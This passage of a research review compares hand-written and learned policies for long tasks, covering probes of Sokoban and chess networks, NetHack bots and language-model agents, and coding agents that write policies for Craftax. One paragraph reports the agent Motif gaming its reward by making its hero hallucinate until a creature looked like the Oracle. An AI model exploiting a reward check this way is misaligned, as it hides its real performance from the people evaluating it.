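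The account also doesn't guarantee how the agent will behave in new levels. Bastani and colleagues could prove that their repaired tree never loses at toy Pong, whereas the Sokoban experiments show only what happened in the levels tested. A network may not even follow a sound planning method found inside it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied the network of the chess program Leela, which earlier researchers had found to look several moves ahead. They recorded its preferred move after each of its 15 layers, without the search program that normally assists it. In 8,648 puzzles, the network preferred the right move in a middle layer but a different one by the final layer.

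The look-ahead was working normally in these puzzles, so someone who had found only that mechanism would have mispredicted the network's move in all of them. The later layers increasingly favoured safe moves, but 87.3 per cent of the solutions involved sacrificing a piece. When Sandmann and colleagues steered the network away from safe play, it solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles it had been getting wrong.

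The Sokoban plans are also short compared with those needed for long tasks. Episodes in the experiments by Bush and colleagues last at most 120 steps, and the channels for distant moves cover roughly the next 10 to 50 steps. A map of arrows suits a puzzle with a fully visible board and only local moves. It is much less clear what to look for in a network that has to store information about a tool the agent left behind 5,000 steps earlier.

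### Reading other agents

The two teams found similar structures in other networks that play Sokoban. Taufeeque and colleagues found plan channels and extension kernels in four more networks of the same design. Bush and colleagues could read plans from a network of a more common design that has no memory, and the routes improved from one layer to the next. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) applies their probes for the agent's moves to newer recurrent networks. A four-layer network started with a more complete plan than a two-layer network, but the two-layer network caught up over the first few steps, and the two solved almost the same share of levels.

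Language models are harder to read with probes. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, walk to a goal on a grid. Their probes recovered a rough map of the grid and plans several moves long. The model's activations held more of the map and longer plans before it reasoned in text, and more about the next move afterwards. The model encodes the map non-linearly, so reading it takes a more complex probe than those used for Sokoban, and a more complex probe can compute more of the map itself instead of reading it from the activations.

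The same experiments show why researchers want to look inside agents. On grids with a key but no door, the agent still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves were towards the key. An observer can't tell from this whether the agent had a goal of collecting keys or was simply confused. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) nevertheless studies only behaviour. It tests agents from more than 100 training procedures, each in over 250 unfamiliar environments, and aims to predict from an agent's training which goals it will pursue elsewhere. This approach can cover far more agents than anyone could analyse internally by hand, but it doesn't reveal how any of them chooses its actions.

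Some of the manual work may be automated. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave teams of AI agents a trained Sokoban network and asked them whether it forms plans. Without web access, the teams recovered on average 8.33 of the 11 findings that the researchers had listed from the original study by Bush and colleagues, which Chung co-wrote. The teams were good at probing but weaker at interventions, and they did not find that the network searches from both ends. The original paper had been public for more than a year, so it may have been in the language models' training data. But other systems using some of the same models recovered less than a fifth of the findings, apparently because early on they chose unsuitable things to probe for.

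## NetHack: hand-written programs against learned policies

NetHack, a text-terminal game from 1987, includes Sokoban puzzles, but they are only a small part of it. To win, or *ascend*, the player must explore a dungeon of more than 50 levels, take an amulet from the bottom and carry it back to the surface. In 2021, hand-written programs beat learned policies by a wide margin.

### A long game with one life

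Winning a game of NetHack takes tens or hundreds of thousands of steps. NetHack generates a new dungeon for each game, so a player can't memorise a route. Death is permanent, so a single mistake can undo 40,000 steps of progress.

Much of the information a player needs is not on the screen. The player sees only the explored parts of the current level and doesn't know what many items do. The right action may also depend on something that happened much earlier in the game. For example, prayer can save a starving hero, but not if the hero prayed recently. The longest Karel tasks mostly consist of repeating a routine, whereas a NetHack player has to keep track of many such facts at once.

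Even simple actions take several steps because the agent plays by pressing keys. To throw a dagger, it presses "t", then the letter of the dagger in its inventory, then a direction. The same key can do something else in a menu. One of the standard neural agents learned slowly because it often got stuck exploring menus.

### The 2021 challenge

The NetHack Challenge at the 2021 NeurIPS machine learning conference was open to both trained agents and hand-written bots. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) reports 483 entrants and 631 submissions over 144 days. Each final submission played 4,096 games. The hero's role changed from game to game, so an agent had to play weak characters such as Tourists as well as strong ones such as Valkyries.

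The organisers ranked agents by number of wins, then by median game score. No agent came close to winning the game, so the median decided the ranking. Hand-written bots took the top three places. AutoAscend, which came first, had a median of 5,300 points, nearly three times that of the best neural entry. The highest score by a hand-written bot in a single game was five times the highest by a neural entry.

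The best neural entry, RAPH, was largely hand-written. Its rules handled eating, exploring and managing items, and a neural network took over when a monster was near. The network trained on episodes made by joining the parts of games where a monster was in view, so it never had to learn from the long stretches in between. The strongest fully neural entry, from the company Kakao Brain, finished behind RAPH. It used separate policies for five of the harder roles and a single policy for the rest, each trained for 10 billion steps.

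The threefold margin is a difference in points, which measure progress towards winning only roughly. An agent can earn points by killing monsters or collecting gold without heading for the amulet. Because the median score counted, teams had a reason to protect their weakest characters. Some agents stopped playing once they had enough points, and some stayed near the top of the dungeon. Hambro and colleagues found signs of both in RAPH's games.

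### How AutoAscend plays

AutoAscend has two parts. One maintains a description of the game, and the other uses it to decide what to do.

The second part of the *AutoAscend* code is made of *strategies*, which are behaviours with conditions for starting them. Functions called "repeat", "until" and "preempt" combine strategies into larger ones, and "preempt" lets an urgent strategy interrupt another. For example, if a jackal appears while the hero is exploring, the combat strategy interrupts exploration. If the hero's health gets too low, emergency healing interrupts combat. Once the danger has passed, the hero can go back to exploring. The four rules that NEXUS uses for Seaquest also put urgent needs first, but the skills they select are neural, whereas AutoAscend's are written in code, down to each keypress.

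In combat, the bot chooses among 34 actions. Thirty-two of them are moving, striking, shooting or zapping a wand in one of eight directions. The other two are waiting and writing "Elbereth" on the ground, which keeps some monsters away. A hand-written formula scores every action, and the bot takes the highest-scoring one. Its damage calculations draw on NetHack's code and on data from a players' wiki.

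The rules for food are short enough to give in full:

1. Eat fresh, safe corpses from the ground until full.
2. If there are none and the hero is hungry, eat rations from the inventory.
3. As a last resort, pray when the hero is fainting, but not within 500 turns of the last prayer.

The team found that these rules improved results significantly, especially for roles that are weak in combat. The third rule allows a prayer only once the hero is fainting, which helps to explain why the organisers found that the hero fainted from hunger at some point in 93 per cent of AutoAscend's games, compared with 26 per cent for the second-placed bot. Waiting this long is risky because a fainted hero can't fight back, and about a third of AutoAscend's games ended while the hero was in this state. An engineer could try changing "fainting" to "weak", an earlier stage of hunger, and running the games again.

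Rule 3 also needs a memory. Seaquest displays the submarine's remaining oxygen, but NetHack doesn't display the time since the last prayer, so the program has to store it. AutoAscend stores a great deal more:

- a map of every level visited, including where each staircase leads
- how often it has searched each square
- the position of shops and altars, and the age of corpses
- the contents of its bags
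- what it has worked out about unidentified items

The program identifies items partly by elimination. Each appearance in a game belongs to one kind of object, so if pink potions turn out to heal, potions of other colours must do something else. Shop prices give further clues. A clue from one level can help identify an item many levels later, without the program looking back through thousands of observations.

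### Learned agents since 2021

In 2023, Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus trained neural networks to imitate AutoAscend's games. This reverses the usual direction of distillation, since a network that people can't read learns from a program. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2023 work as evidence that dividing play into higher and lower levels helps in NetHack.

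Another neural agent, Motif, learned from rewards based on a language model's judgement of what looked like progress. It had an unprecedented 40 per cent success rate at finding the Oracle, a character some way down the dungeon. But according to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), it had learned to make its hero hallucinate, and so see monsters as other creatures, until something next to the hero looked like the Oracle. This counted as success because the task's reward function checked only the symbol on the screen.

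Language models can also play NetHack directly, without training on it. *Playing NetHack with LLMs* (Jeurissen, Perez-Liebana and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first such agent, NetPlay. Researchers now usually compare these agents on BALROG, a benchmark of several games. According to Epoch AI, a research group, BALROG's NetHack score depends on the highest dungeon level and experience level the agent reaches. For each of the two, BALROG looks up what percentage of the human players who got that far went on to win. The score is the higher percentage, so a score of 20 means that about one in five of those players won.

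Cupiał and colleagues tested whether hand-written code helps a language model play NetHack. Their library, CodeHack, has 78 skills, such as "explore", "fight" and "pray". A skill keeps pressing keys until it finishes or something unexpected happens, such as the hero losing health. With these skills instead of single keypresses, GPT-5 reached the fourth dungeon level in 84 per cent of games, up from 3 per cent. Across 14 models, the average BALROG score rose from 0.69 to 1.98 per cent, and the cost per game fell by 86 per cent because the models made fewer decisions.

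*PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives coding agents a better memory. Its system writes every observation, action and result to a text file, which the agent searches with code. Each agent plays five games in a row and keeps the same file for all of them.

| Agent | BALROG score | What the score is | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, single keypresses | 1.78% | Average | Cupiał and colleagues |
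| GPT-5, CodeHack skills | 4.64% | Average | Cupiał and colleagues |
| GPT-6 Astra, standard BALROG agent | 20.61% | Best of 5 games | Fox and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6, coding agent with full log | 25.66% | Best first game of 10 agents | Fox and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6, coding agent without log | 13.5% | Best of 5 games, averaged over agents | Fox and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6, coding agent with full log | 24.5% | Best of 5 games, averaged over agents | Fox and colleagues |
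| GPT-5.6, coding agent with full log | 40.8% | Best game of any agent | Fox and colleagues |

The averages and best results are not comparable, because luck matters so much in NetHack. CodeHack's games were also limited to 5,000 steps, and the coding agents' games to 20,000. The comparison with and without the log is the most informative. The log helped only modestly in the first game, and most of its benefit came in later games. But all five games used the same random seed, so an agent could use what it had learned about that particular dungeon, which a player starting a new game of NetHack can't do.

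Kenny (2026) reports in *An LLM Beat NetHack* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won the game on a public server on 21 September 2026, on its third attempt and after 37,140 game turns. Kenny believes this is the first recorded win by a language-model agent. The model wrote its own harness, the software that connects it to the game, which includes helper code for tedious jobs and keeps notes in files. Kenny neither wrote nor read any of the code. The model could also consult NetHack's source code, and it played a Valkyrie, one of the easier roles.

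Hand-written bots are no longer the only agents to have won NetHack. The new winner was not a program policy, because its helper code handled only part of the play and a neural network made the decisions in between. AutoAscend's results are game scores, which can't be converted to the BALROG scale, so these figures don't show how the average language-model agent compares with AutoAscend.

In *Beating the frontier on NetHack*, Ryan, Khan and Wilson (2026) describe the wins by bots and AI so far as narrow and attribute them to lucky seeds and easy roles. Their company, Antithesis, makes software-testing tools that search for unusual behaviour in programs. Its system finds a winning sequence of moves within five minutes on nearly 80 per cent of seeds. This differs from winning an ordinary game, where a player has one life, because the search can abandon a path that ends in death and try another.

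### Writing the program and learning it

The program AutoAscend plays NetHack competently over thousands of steps. According to NetHackWiki's *Bot* page, an older bot, based on the hand-written program BotHack, first won the game in January 2015. It played an earlier version of the game, and Hambro and colleagues note that the early bots often exploited weaknesses that the developers later removed. Hambro and colleagues knew of no bot that had won version 3.6.6, the one used in the challenge. Still, these programs are strong evidence that the main barrier to a symbolic policy for NetHack was learning one automatically, rather than expressing one as a program. Researchers have since learned such a program automatically for Craftax, a similar game.

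Hambro and colleagues say the hand-written bots won the challenge partly because they started with decades of players' knowledge, while the neural agents had to discover most of it by trial and error. A programmer who knows that the Gnomish Mines contain a town can write a strategy called "Find Minetown", but there is no obvious way to give a neural agent the same advice. Learning which early decisions led to a much later reward was also an unsolved problem. The challenge therefore does not show that programs are inherently better than networks at long games.

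Cupiał and colleagues separate these factors better in their training experiments, which keep the kind of network the same and change only the available actions. They trained two small language models on the game score by reinforcement learning. Over the course of training, the average depth the models reached rose by 0.4 dungeon levels with single keypresses and by 2.7 with hand-written skills. The skills also gave the models a better start, so the final gap was larger, at 5.2 levels with skills against 1.5 without. One skill can take many game steps, so the models with skills saw more of the game in each round of training, but that is part of how skills make a long task easier to learn. The result suggests that much of the difficulty lies in learning routines that a programmer can write down.

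Writing them down takes a lot of expert work, though. Hambro and colleagues say the hand-written entries often ran to many thousands of lines, and programs of that size may be too long for anyone to read. Much of AutoAscend's code deals with special cases. For example, if the hero falls into a vault, the bot drops its gold and follows the guard to the exit. CodeHack's programmers did not write a skill for this, and GPT-5 got stuck in a vault until it went back to single keypresses and dropped the gold itself. A bot without a language model has no such fallback when it meets a case its programmers didn't foresee.

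AutoAscend rarely gets far, even with all this code. Its median score is 5,300 points, while the lowest possible score for a winning game is 12,200 and human winners average nearly seven million. When it played as a Valkyrie, about one game in 20 passed 30,000 points or reached the tenth dungeon level, usually not both. There are about 40 more levels below the tenth.

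## Policies written by coding agents

People wrote AutoAscend by hand. A coding agent can do most of that work by itself, in much the way a programmer would:

1. The agent receives a description of the task, including what the policy will observe and which actions it can take, and usually a simulator to try things in.
2. It writes a policy as an ordinary program, typically in Python.
3. It runs the program for some episodes and examines the scores and the failures.
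4. It revises the program and returns to step 3, until the program is good enough or the budget runs out.

The finished program acts without the language model. It can keep variables from one step to the next, as AutoAscend does with the time of its last prayer. The language model's weights stay fixed, so everything the agent learns about the task has to go into the program.

Running a program costs far less than asking a model for every move. In *AutoHarness* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote programs for 16 one-player text games, with up to 256 rounds of revision. The programs earned an average reward of 0.870. GPT-5.2, a stronger model, earned 0.844 when it chose every move itself at a high reasoning setting. Testing GPT-5.2 with and without reasoning cost about $640, while running the programs cost almost nothing. *Code to Control* (2026) also describes using computation to write the program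 instead of to choose each move, but suggests that planning during play may still be better when an agent has to look far ahead.

### From robot commands to evolved programs

Language models wrote control code before they could revise it by themselves. In *Code as Policies* (2022), researchers at Google showed a model a few commands with matching robot code, and it wrote code for new commands by combining functions for detecting objects and moving the robot. Voyager, an agent that Wang, Xie and colleagues built for the game Minecraft in 2023, built up reusable skills, stored as code, through trial and error in the game. Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Code as Agent Harness*, argue that code suits trial and error because a computer can run it and a failure leaves a trace to inspect.

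Other researchers adapted genetic programming by using a language model, instead of random edits, to change and combine programs. In *Code Evolution for Control*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to evolve a 59-line program for the moon lander. It succeeded in 70 per cent of episodes, compared with 60 per cent for a neural policy trained on about as many steps, but its average return was lower (144 against 214). The search scored each program on only ten episodes, so the difference in success may amount to a single landing. The search did much better when the model was told how episodes had failed. With about 45 calls to the model, this version reached an average return of 67, while two versions with less feedback stayed below 10.

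*Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to games with an opponent. In each iteration, a language model receives the code of the strongest current mix of strategies, or a summary of that code, and writes a program to beat the mix, which is then added to the collection of strategies. The researchers tested the result in 1,000-round matches of rock-paper-scissors against 43 hand-written bots. On a score that combines average and worst results, their best version got 122, while a neural version of the same method got −532. An older algorithm based on minimising regret did better than both, with 148.5.

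*MEMENTO* (Sygkounas, Aregbede and colleagues, 2026) studies tasks that require many dependent actions. In one, a robot arm solves a four-cube Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which takes at least 15 moves. Success is too rare at first to guide the search, so a language model begins by writing and improving a program that scores partial progress. The language model then evolves the policy and keeps a list of edits that failed. The final policies succeeded 97 per cent of the time, whereas programs that the model wrote without revision never did. The best policy also solved the puzzle in nine of ten trials on a real robot. In a second task, policies that evolved in three simulated kitchens worked in 78 per cent of unfamiliar ones, while policies that evolved in a single kitchen worked in only two or three of 29.

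### Reading the simulator's source code

A simulator's source code specifies how each action changes the state and what earns a reward. *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tests how well a coding agent can perform by reading that code.

The coding agent was OpenAI's Codex with GPT-6 Astra. The 16 tasks were StarCraft battles, coordination problems with simple moving particles, small grid puzzles from the MiniGrid collection, and simulated landers and walkers. The agent could run up to 1,600 episodes per task but could not train any models. It submitted the program with the best average over 100 validation episodes. During play, the program received the same observations as the neural policies and had no access to the source code. In StarCraft, each unit ran its own copy of the program using what that unit could observe.

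The programs beat model-free methods in 15 of the 16 tasks. The exception was a battle of eight Marines against nine, where the programs won 85 per cent of the time and a neural method called QMIX won 95 per cent. *Model-based* methods, which learn to predict the effects of actions, did better than the programs in four tasks, including both walking tasks.

The programs also needed much less experience. In DoorKey, a MiniGrid puzzle, the player has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agent needed 1,789 environment steps to reach 80 per cent success, compared with 400,000 for DreamerV3, a model-based method. The 1,789 steps include the 100 episodes that confirmed the result, so there can't have been much trial and error before them. In one of the particle tasks the agent used 2,500 steps, which is exactly 100 episodes of 25 steps, so the first program it tried must have passed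 in all three runs.

Walking took much more practice. The agent needed 529,773 practice steps to reach the target on flat ground, not far below the 633,333 that PPO, a standard neural method, needed.

Reading the source also helped when rewards were rare. Zhang and colleagues removed every StarCraft reward except the one for the outcome of the battle. QMIX then won no battles on any of the four maps, while newly written programs won every battle on three of them and 56 per cent on the fourth. This matters for long tasks, where rewards often arrive late, but these 16 tasks allow at most 2,000 steps per episode, compared with 100,000 in Craftax, for which a coding agent has also written a policy.

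### Policies from recorded data

In a second set of experiments, the agent received recorded data and the source code but could not run the simulator. Researchers call this *offline* learning. The scores below are averages on a scale where 100 is roughly an expert's score.

| Tasks | Coding agent | Best baseline | Baseline's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering a point through mazes | 176.9 | CQL | 62.0 |
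| Walking a four-legged robot through mazes | 71.7 | IQL | 63.0 |
| Kitchen jobs with a robot arm | 90.2 | IQL | 54.4 |
| Running, hopping and walking | 59.9 | CQL | 80.6 |
| Manipulation with a robot hand | 17.4 | Behaviour cloning | 34.8 |

CQL and IQL are versions of Q-learning for recorded data. Behaviour cloning trains a network to copy the recorded actions.

The agent did best where it could turn the rules into a plan. For the largest maze, it estimated from the data that slowing from 5 to 0.25 units per second takes about 20 steps and 0.48 units of distance, so its program brakes before reaching a corner.

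There is no such simple calculation for walking, so the agent imitated the recordings instead. For one walker, it chose the version that best matched actions followed by high rewards. When Zhang and colleagues ran that program, the walker ended up behind its starting point in at least 67 of 100 episodes. They don't identify a single cause, but an agent that can't run the simulator can't collect new examples in the states its policy reaches. VIPER collects such examples to keep mistakes from building up.

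### A readable rule and an unreadable program

One of the StarCraft programs controls three Stalkers, which shoot, and five Zealots, which fight at close range, against three Stalkers and six Zealots. Its main rule for a Stalker is:

A Stalker retreats if the nearest enemy Zealot is within 2.8 units, or if the Zealot is within 5.7 units and the Stalker attacked fewer than four steps ago. Otherwise, it attacks if a target is in range.

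Players call this tactic kiting. A reader can predict that a Stalker with a Zealot four units away will back off if it has just fired and shoot if it hasn't. To choose a direction, the program adds up a push away from each visible enemy, with strength 1 divided by the distance. An enemy two units to the right pushes the Stalker left with strength 0.5, and one four units to the left pushes it right with strength 0.25, so the Stalker tends to go left. The full program also takes crowding into account.

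The code also makes the program's weaknesses easy to find. The program identifies the map from the length of the observation list, and for the first 14 steps it moves the Zealots six steps up and eight to the right, whatever the enemy does. It won every battle under normal conditions, but only 6 per cent when Zhang and colleagues reduced each unit's sight range from nine to five. After the agent revised the code once, without running it, the program won 34 per cent. Similar revisions worked much better in MiniGrid, where programs that almost always failed with a smaller field of view succeeded at least 98 per cent of the time after one revision.

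The half-cheetah policy is a program too, but nobody could read it in this way. Zhang and colleagues had banned neural networks in the offline experiments, so the agent used *kernel regression* to predict actions from ten recorded runs with 10,000 steps in total. In its basic form, this method calculates each part of the action as

w₁k(s, s₁) + w₂k(s, s₂) + w₃k(s, s₃) + …

where s is the current state, s₁, s₂ and so on are recorded states, k measures how similar two states are, and the weights w come from fitting the data. The policy scored 41.0, about the same as the runs it learned from.

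The code for this calculation is short, but the behaviour depends on the stored states and weights. If the program keeps all 10,000 states, working out one action by hand takes 10,000 comparisons. A program for Hopper, a one-legged robot, used 48,000 recorded states. Zhang and colleagues describe their programs as interpretable decision rules rather than opaque mappings. That description is fair for the Stalkers but not for these controllers.

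### Is reading the source fair?

The agent can learn from the source code what the baselines have to learn by acting, so a comparison of environment steps favours the agent. To measure this advantage, Zhang and colleagues repeated the 16 online tasks with an agent that received only the task description and the interface documentation but could still test its programs. They did the same for the offline kitchen tasks, where neither this agent nor the original could run the simulator. The table shows some of the results. The baseline is the model-free method for each online task and the best of six methods for the kitchen.

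| Task | Measure | Baseline | Without source | With source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight Marines against nine | Wins | 94.8% | 79.0% | 85.3% |
| Stalkers and Zealots | Wins | 6.3% | 93.0% | 100% |
| DoorKey | Successes | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Moon lander, no wind | Return | 228 | 291 | 290 |
| Two-legged walker, flat ground | Return | 209 | 236 | 296 |
| Kitchen, few complete examples | Score | 59.9 | 40.9 | 96.2 |

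Across the 16 online tasks, the source improved the score in eight, lowered it slightly in three and made no difference in five. Even without it, the agent beat the model-free baseline in the same 15 tasks. Access to the source therefore can't be the main reason for those wins. (The agent's scores come from the validation runs it used to choose its programs, so they may be slightly flattering.)

In the kitchen datasets, the recorded rewards show that the robot finished a job but not which one. The source code defines when each object counts as done, and the agent used these definitions to sort the recordings by job. Without them, it scored below the best baseline on both datasets.

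Merler, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents for Generalized Task and Motion Planning Problems*, found a similar pattern in 28 simulated robot tasks. Access to the source code raised GPT-6 Astra's average success from 86 to 95 per cent. In a task that involved putting cubes into particular bins, the agent without access wrote a rule that worked for four cubes but failed in every test with 20. When it had access, its program could read each cube's correct bin. Claude Opus 5, given the source code, reached 84 per cent when it could run its own tests but only 28 per cent when it could not run anything.

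An environment's source code can also contain a controller alongside the rules. In Gymnasium, a widely used library of test environments, the file for the two-legged walker includes a hand-written demonstration controller with a speed threshold of 0.29. One of the agent's early walking programs used the same threshold, which the agent later lowered to 0.22. The agent may have started from that controller instead of working out a gait from the physics.

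A language model can draw on what it learned about popular benchmarks in training even when it can't see their source code. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, tried to measure this in games where players must cooperate with unfamiliar partners. Their agents had neither the simulator's source code nor internet access. GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six standard layouts of the cooking game Overcooked V2, yet its programs worked together better than every baseline on all six. The agents also did well on two new layouts the researchers designed, so memorised solutions are unlikely to explain the results.

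The programs were weaker in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can't see their own cards and must infer them from hints. When paired with copies of themselves, the best programs averaged 21.9 points out of 25, compared with about 24.5 for neural policies. Chirra and colleagues suspect that it is hard to write code that updates a player's beliefs from a long history of play, something recurrent networks learn to do over billions of steps.

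## Craftax: a program policy for a game of 100,000 steps

Craftax is a much longer test for coding agents, because a player who wants to reach the last floor has to prepare for enemies that appear thousands of steps later. Neural policies have never got far in it. In November 2026, a program that coding agents wrote and revised reached the last floor in about half of its games.

### The game

*Craftax* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) extends the survival game Crafter with dungeons, magic and combat inspired by NetHack. The world has nine floors, from the surface (floor 0) down to a graveyard (floor 8) where the player has to defeat a boss called the Necromancer. On the way down, the player gathers wood, stone, iron and diamonds, makes tools and armour, fights, and has to eat, drink and sleep. The player has 43 possible actions and sees only 9 by 11 squares at a time. Four of the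 floors are dark except where the player places torches.

Early choices in Craftax affect the player late in the game. The player earns an experience point for reaching each new floor and spends it on strength, dexterity or intelligence, which affects every later fight. Potions come in several colours whose effects change from game to game, so the player has to learn and remember what each one does. A zombie on the surface has 5 health points, while a frost troll on floor 7 has 24, and a player without good armour won't last long on the lower floors. Like NetHack, the game generates a new world for every episode.

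Craftax has 67 achievements, worth 1, 3, 5 or 8 points each, for a total of 226. The player also loses 0.1 points for each point of damage and regains 0.1 for each point healed. One of the designers, who knew the rules well and could pause before every move, needed about five hours of play to complete every achievement in a single run for the first time.

### How far neural policies get

Neural policies pick up the easy points and then die on the upper floors. In the 2024 experiments, they rarely got past floor 1, and training one for 10 billion steps instead of 1 billion barely helped. By late 2025, the best agent averaged only 18 per cent of the maximum reward, according to *Multi-Agent Craftax* (2025).

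Since then, researchers have made progress by giving agents better practice. In *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026) had a language model write practice levels as code. An early level might supply extra materials and a ready-made workbench, and a later one might remove them. Agents trained this way achieved an average return of 48.55, or 21 per cent of the maximum, compared with 41.59 for the strongest alternative. They entered floor 2 in 32 per cent of episodes, up from 9 per cent.

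*Anchor-and-Harvest Curriculum* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaced the language model with fixed rules for choosing practice tasks and reached 46.70. Its agents entered floor 2 in 26 per cent of episodes. In more than 30,000 test episodes, they never earned any of the nine most valuable achievements, which belong to the deepest floors. The average episode lasted 1,463 of the 100,000 steps the game allows.

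*Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (Matthews, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) trains agents to pursue any of 512 goals on command, such as holding five pieces of wood or reaching a given floor. Most attempts at hard goals fail, but an agent that fails to find a diamond may still find coal and water on the way. The network therefore estimates the value of each action for all 512 goals at once, so every step of experience can improve every estimate. After a billion steps, one version reached floor 1 on command in 20 per cent of attempts and floor 2 in almost none. A second version did better overall, but the paper still describes Craftax as a game no method had solved.

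### What the program has to work with

*Continuation-Guided LLM Evolution of Program Policies and Goal Compilers in Craftax* (Gallego, 2026) used two coding agents, Codex with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5, to write the policy as a C program. They could save a game and restart it from the same point. They could also read the simulator's source code, an advantage the neural agents didn't have.

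While playing, the program receives 843 numbers at each step and has no access to the simulator's hidden state. Most of the numbers describe what each visible square is made of, what lies on it and which creature stands there. The other 51 cover things like health, hunger and inventory. The program therefore never has to identify objects or creatures from images. Zhu and colleagues' neural agents also received symbolic input, so the type of input doesn't explain the difference in results, but nobody knows how well the method would work from pixels.

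Everything else the program needs has to come from its own memory. It keeps a map of each floor it has visited, with the ladders and the places where it found resources. Later versions also keep a stack of goals, each with conditions for starting, finishing and giving up. Suppose the program is exploring the Ice Realm on floor 7 and runs short of food. It puts "fetch food from floor 6" on top of "explore the Ice Realm" and goes to get food. When the trip ends, the program removes the food goal from the stack and returns to exploring.

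### Five kinds of feedback

The coding agents revised the program in rounds. Gallego started with the simplest kind of feedback and added more detailed kinds when progress stalled. At the end, Gallego ran 25 saved versions on the same 2,048 new worlds. The table shows the last version from each stage.

| Stage | What the agents measured | Reached floor 8 | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole episodes | Return, then arrivals at the deepest floors | 0.29% | 84 |
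| Single floors | How many games that reach one floor go on to the next | 10.45% | 134 |
| Saved games | Arrivals at floor 8, starting from saved games | 15.09% | 145 |
| Goals | Arrivals at floor 8, starting where a goal begins | 30.18% | 153 |
| Predictions and modules | Accuracy of the program's predictions, as well as arrivals | 50.49% | 167 |

The first draft already had an average return of 56, more than the best neural agents. Four rounds of revision raised this to 84, and it stayed there for the next six rounds. By then the program reached floor 8 in six of the 2,048 worlds.

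Some arithmetic shows why it got stuck. A player can reach floor 8 only by getting through all the floors before it, so

P(reach floor 8) = P(reach 1) × P(reach 2 after 1) × … × P(reach 8 after 7)

The real rates differ from floor to floor, but if all eight factors were equal, each would be the eighth root of the total. That is about 48 per cent for the early program (0.0029^(1/8)) and about 92 per cent for the final one (0.5049^(1/8)). Suppose an agent had edited the early program and raised the pass rate on one floor from 48 to 92 per cent. Arrivals at the last floor would have risen from 0.29 to 0.55 per cent of games, which is five more games in 2,048. Someone looking only at whole episodes could easily miss this improvement, but it would be obvious from a count of the games that got past that floor.

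In the second stage, Gallego assigned coding agents to individual floors and had them measure the share of games that went on to the next floor. If an edit was meant for floor 5, an automatic check confirmed that the program took exactly the same actions as before until it reached that floor. The share of games reaching floor 8 rose to 4.74 per cent after one round and 10.45 per cent after three.

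This measure counts a player who arrives at the next floor starving and nearly dead as a success. In the third stage, the agents therefore went back to measuring arrivals at the last floor, but started from saved games. They played 16,384 worlds with the current program and saved the game, along with the program's memory, when the player first reached each floor and at other important moments. They let the old and the edited program continue from the same saved game, with the same initial random numbers. This gave them many late positions to test without replaying the start of every game.

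The fourth stage began with the finding in the logs that about a third of the games that reached the Ice Realm ended with the player dying on a trip back to an earlier floor. Neither the agent for floor 6 nor the one for floor 7 was responsible for these trips, so Gallego made them a separate goal with its own coding agent. The share of games that got through the Ice Realm rose from 41 to 64 per cent, and arrivals at floor 8 rose from 15.09 to 28.08 per cent. The goal stack was added only in the next round, when arrivals rose by another two points, so most of the gain in this stage came from dividing the programming work differently.

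In the last stage, the agents also checked the program's predictions. The program has to predict things it can't observe, such as how much damage is coming, and during development the simulator can supply the true answer at every step. If the program calculates a new prediction without acting on it, the game goes exactly as before, so luck can't affect the comparison. The agents found that the program failed to predict shots from adjacent enemies. Fixing this cut unpredicted hits from 1,778 to 825 in 400 continued games. The agents also added a safety filter, which simulates 24 futures of eight steps each and rejects actions likely to be fatal. Together, the two changes raised arrivals from 30.18 to 36.23 per cent.

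The rest of the improvement came partly from goals the agents added for getting better equipment. They also reorganised the code into modules for navigation, supplies, combat and equipment, each covering several floors. Further rounds of revision brought arrivals to 50.49 per cent. The last of these rounds added little, and only one of five final attempts to improve the program produced a version that passed the test for replacing the old one.

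### When finishing a subgoal hurts

Gallego judges a subgoal by its *continuation value*, the chance of completing the whole task if the program pursues that subgoal now. It is

(chance of completing the task during the subgoal) + (chance of coming back alive) × (chance of completing the task from there)

In Gallego's example, one version of a subgoal succeeds 90 per cent of the time but leaves the player so weak that the chance of reaching the end is only 0.2. Another succeeds 80 per cent of the time and leaves the player well supplied, with a chance of 0.5. If failing the subgoal means failing the task, the values are

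0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40

One version is more than twice as good as the other, even though it fails at its own job twice as often. A coding agent that chose between them by how often they finished that job would keep the worse one.

This happened with real edits too. In one round, Gallego compared how 15 edits affected reaching the next milestone floor and reaching floor 8. The rank correlation between the two effects was −0.71, where −1 means exactly opposite orders. One edit to the early floors lowered arrivals at floor 3 by 1.85 percentage points but raised arrivals at floor 8 by 4.33. Three others raised arrivals at floor 5 by about eight points without a clear benefit at the end. An agent therefore can't safely use local and final success as substitutes for each other, though 15 edits are too few to show that the two usually conflict.

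Better information can also lead to worse decisions. The agents built a model that predicted when food and water would run out, and a planner that used it. The planner halved the time the player spent awake without water, but it also sent the player to water that enemies were guarding, so arrivals at floor 8 fell by 2.34 points.

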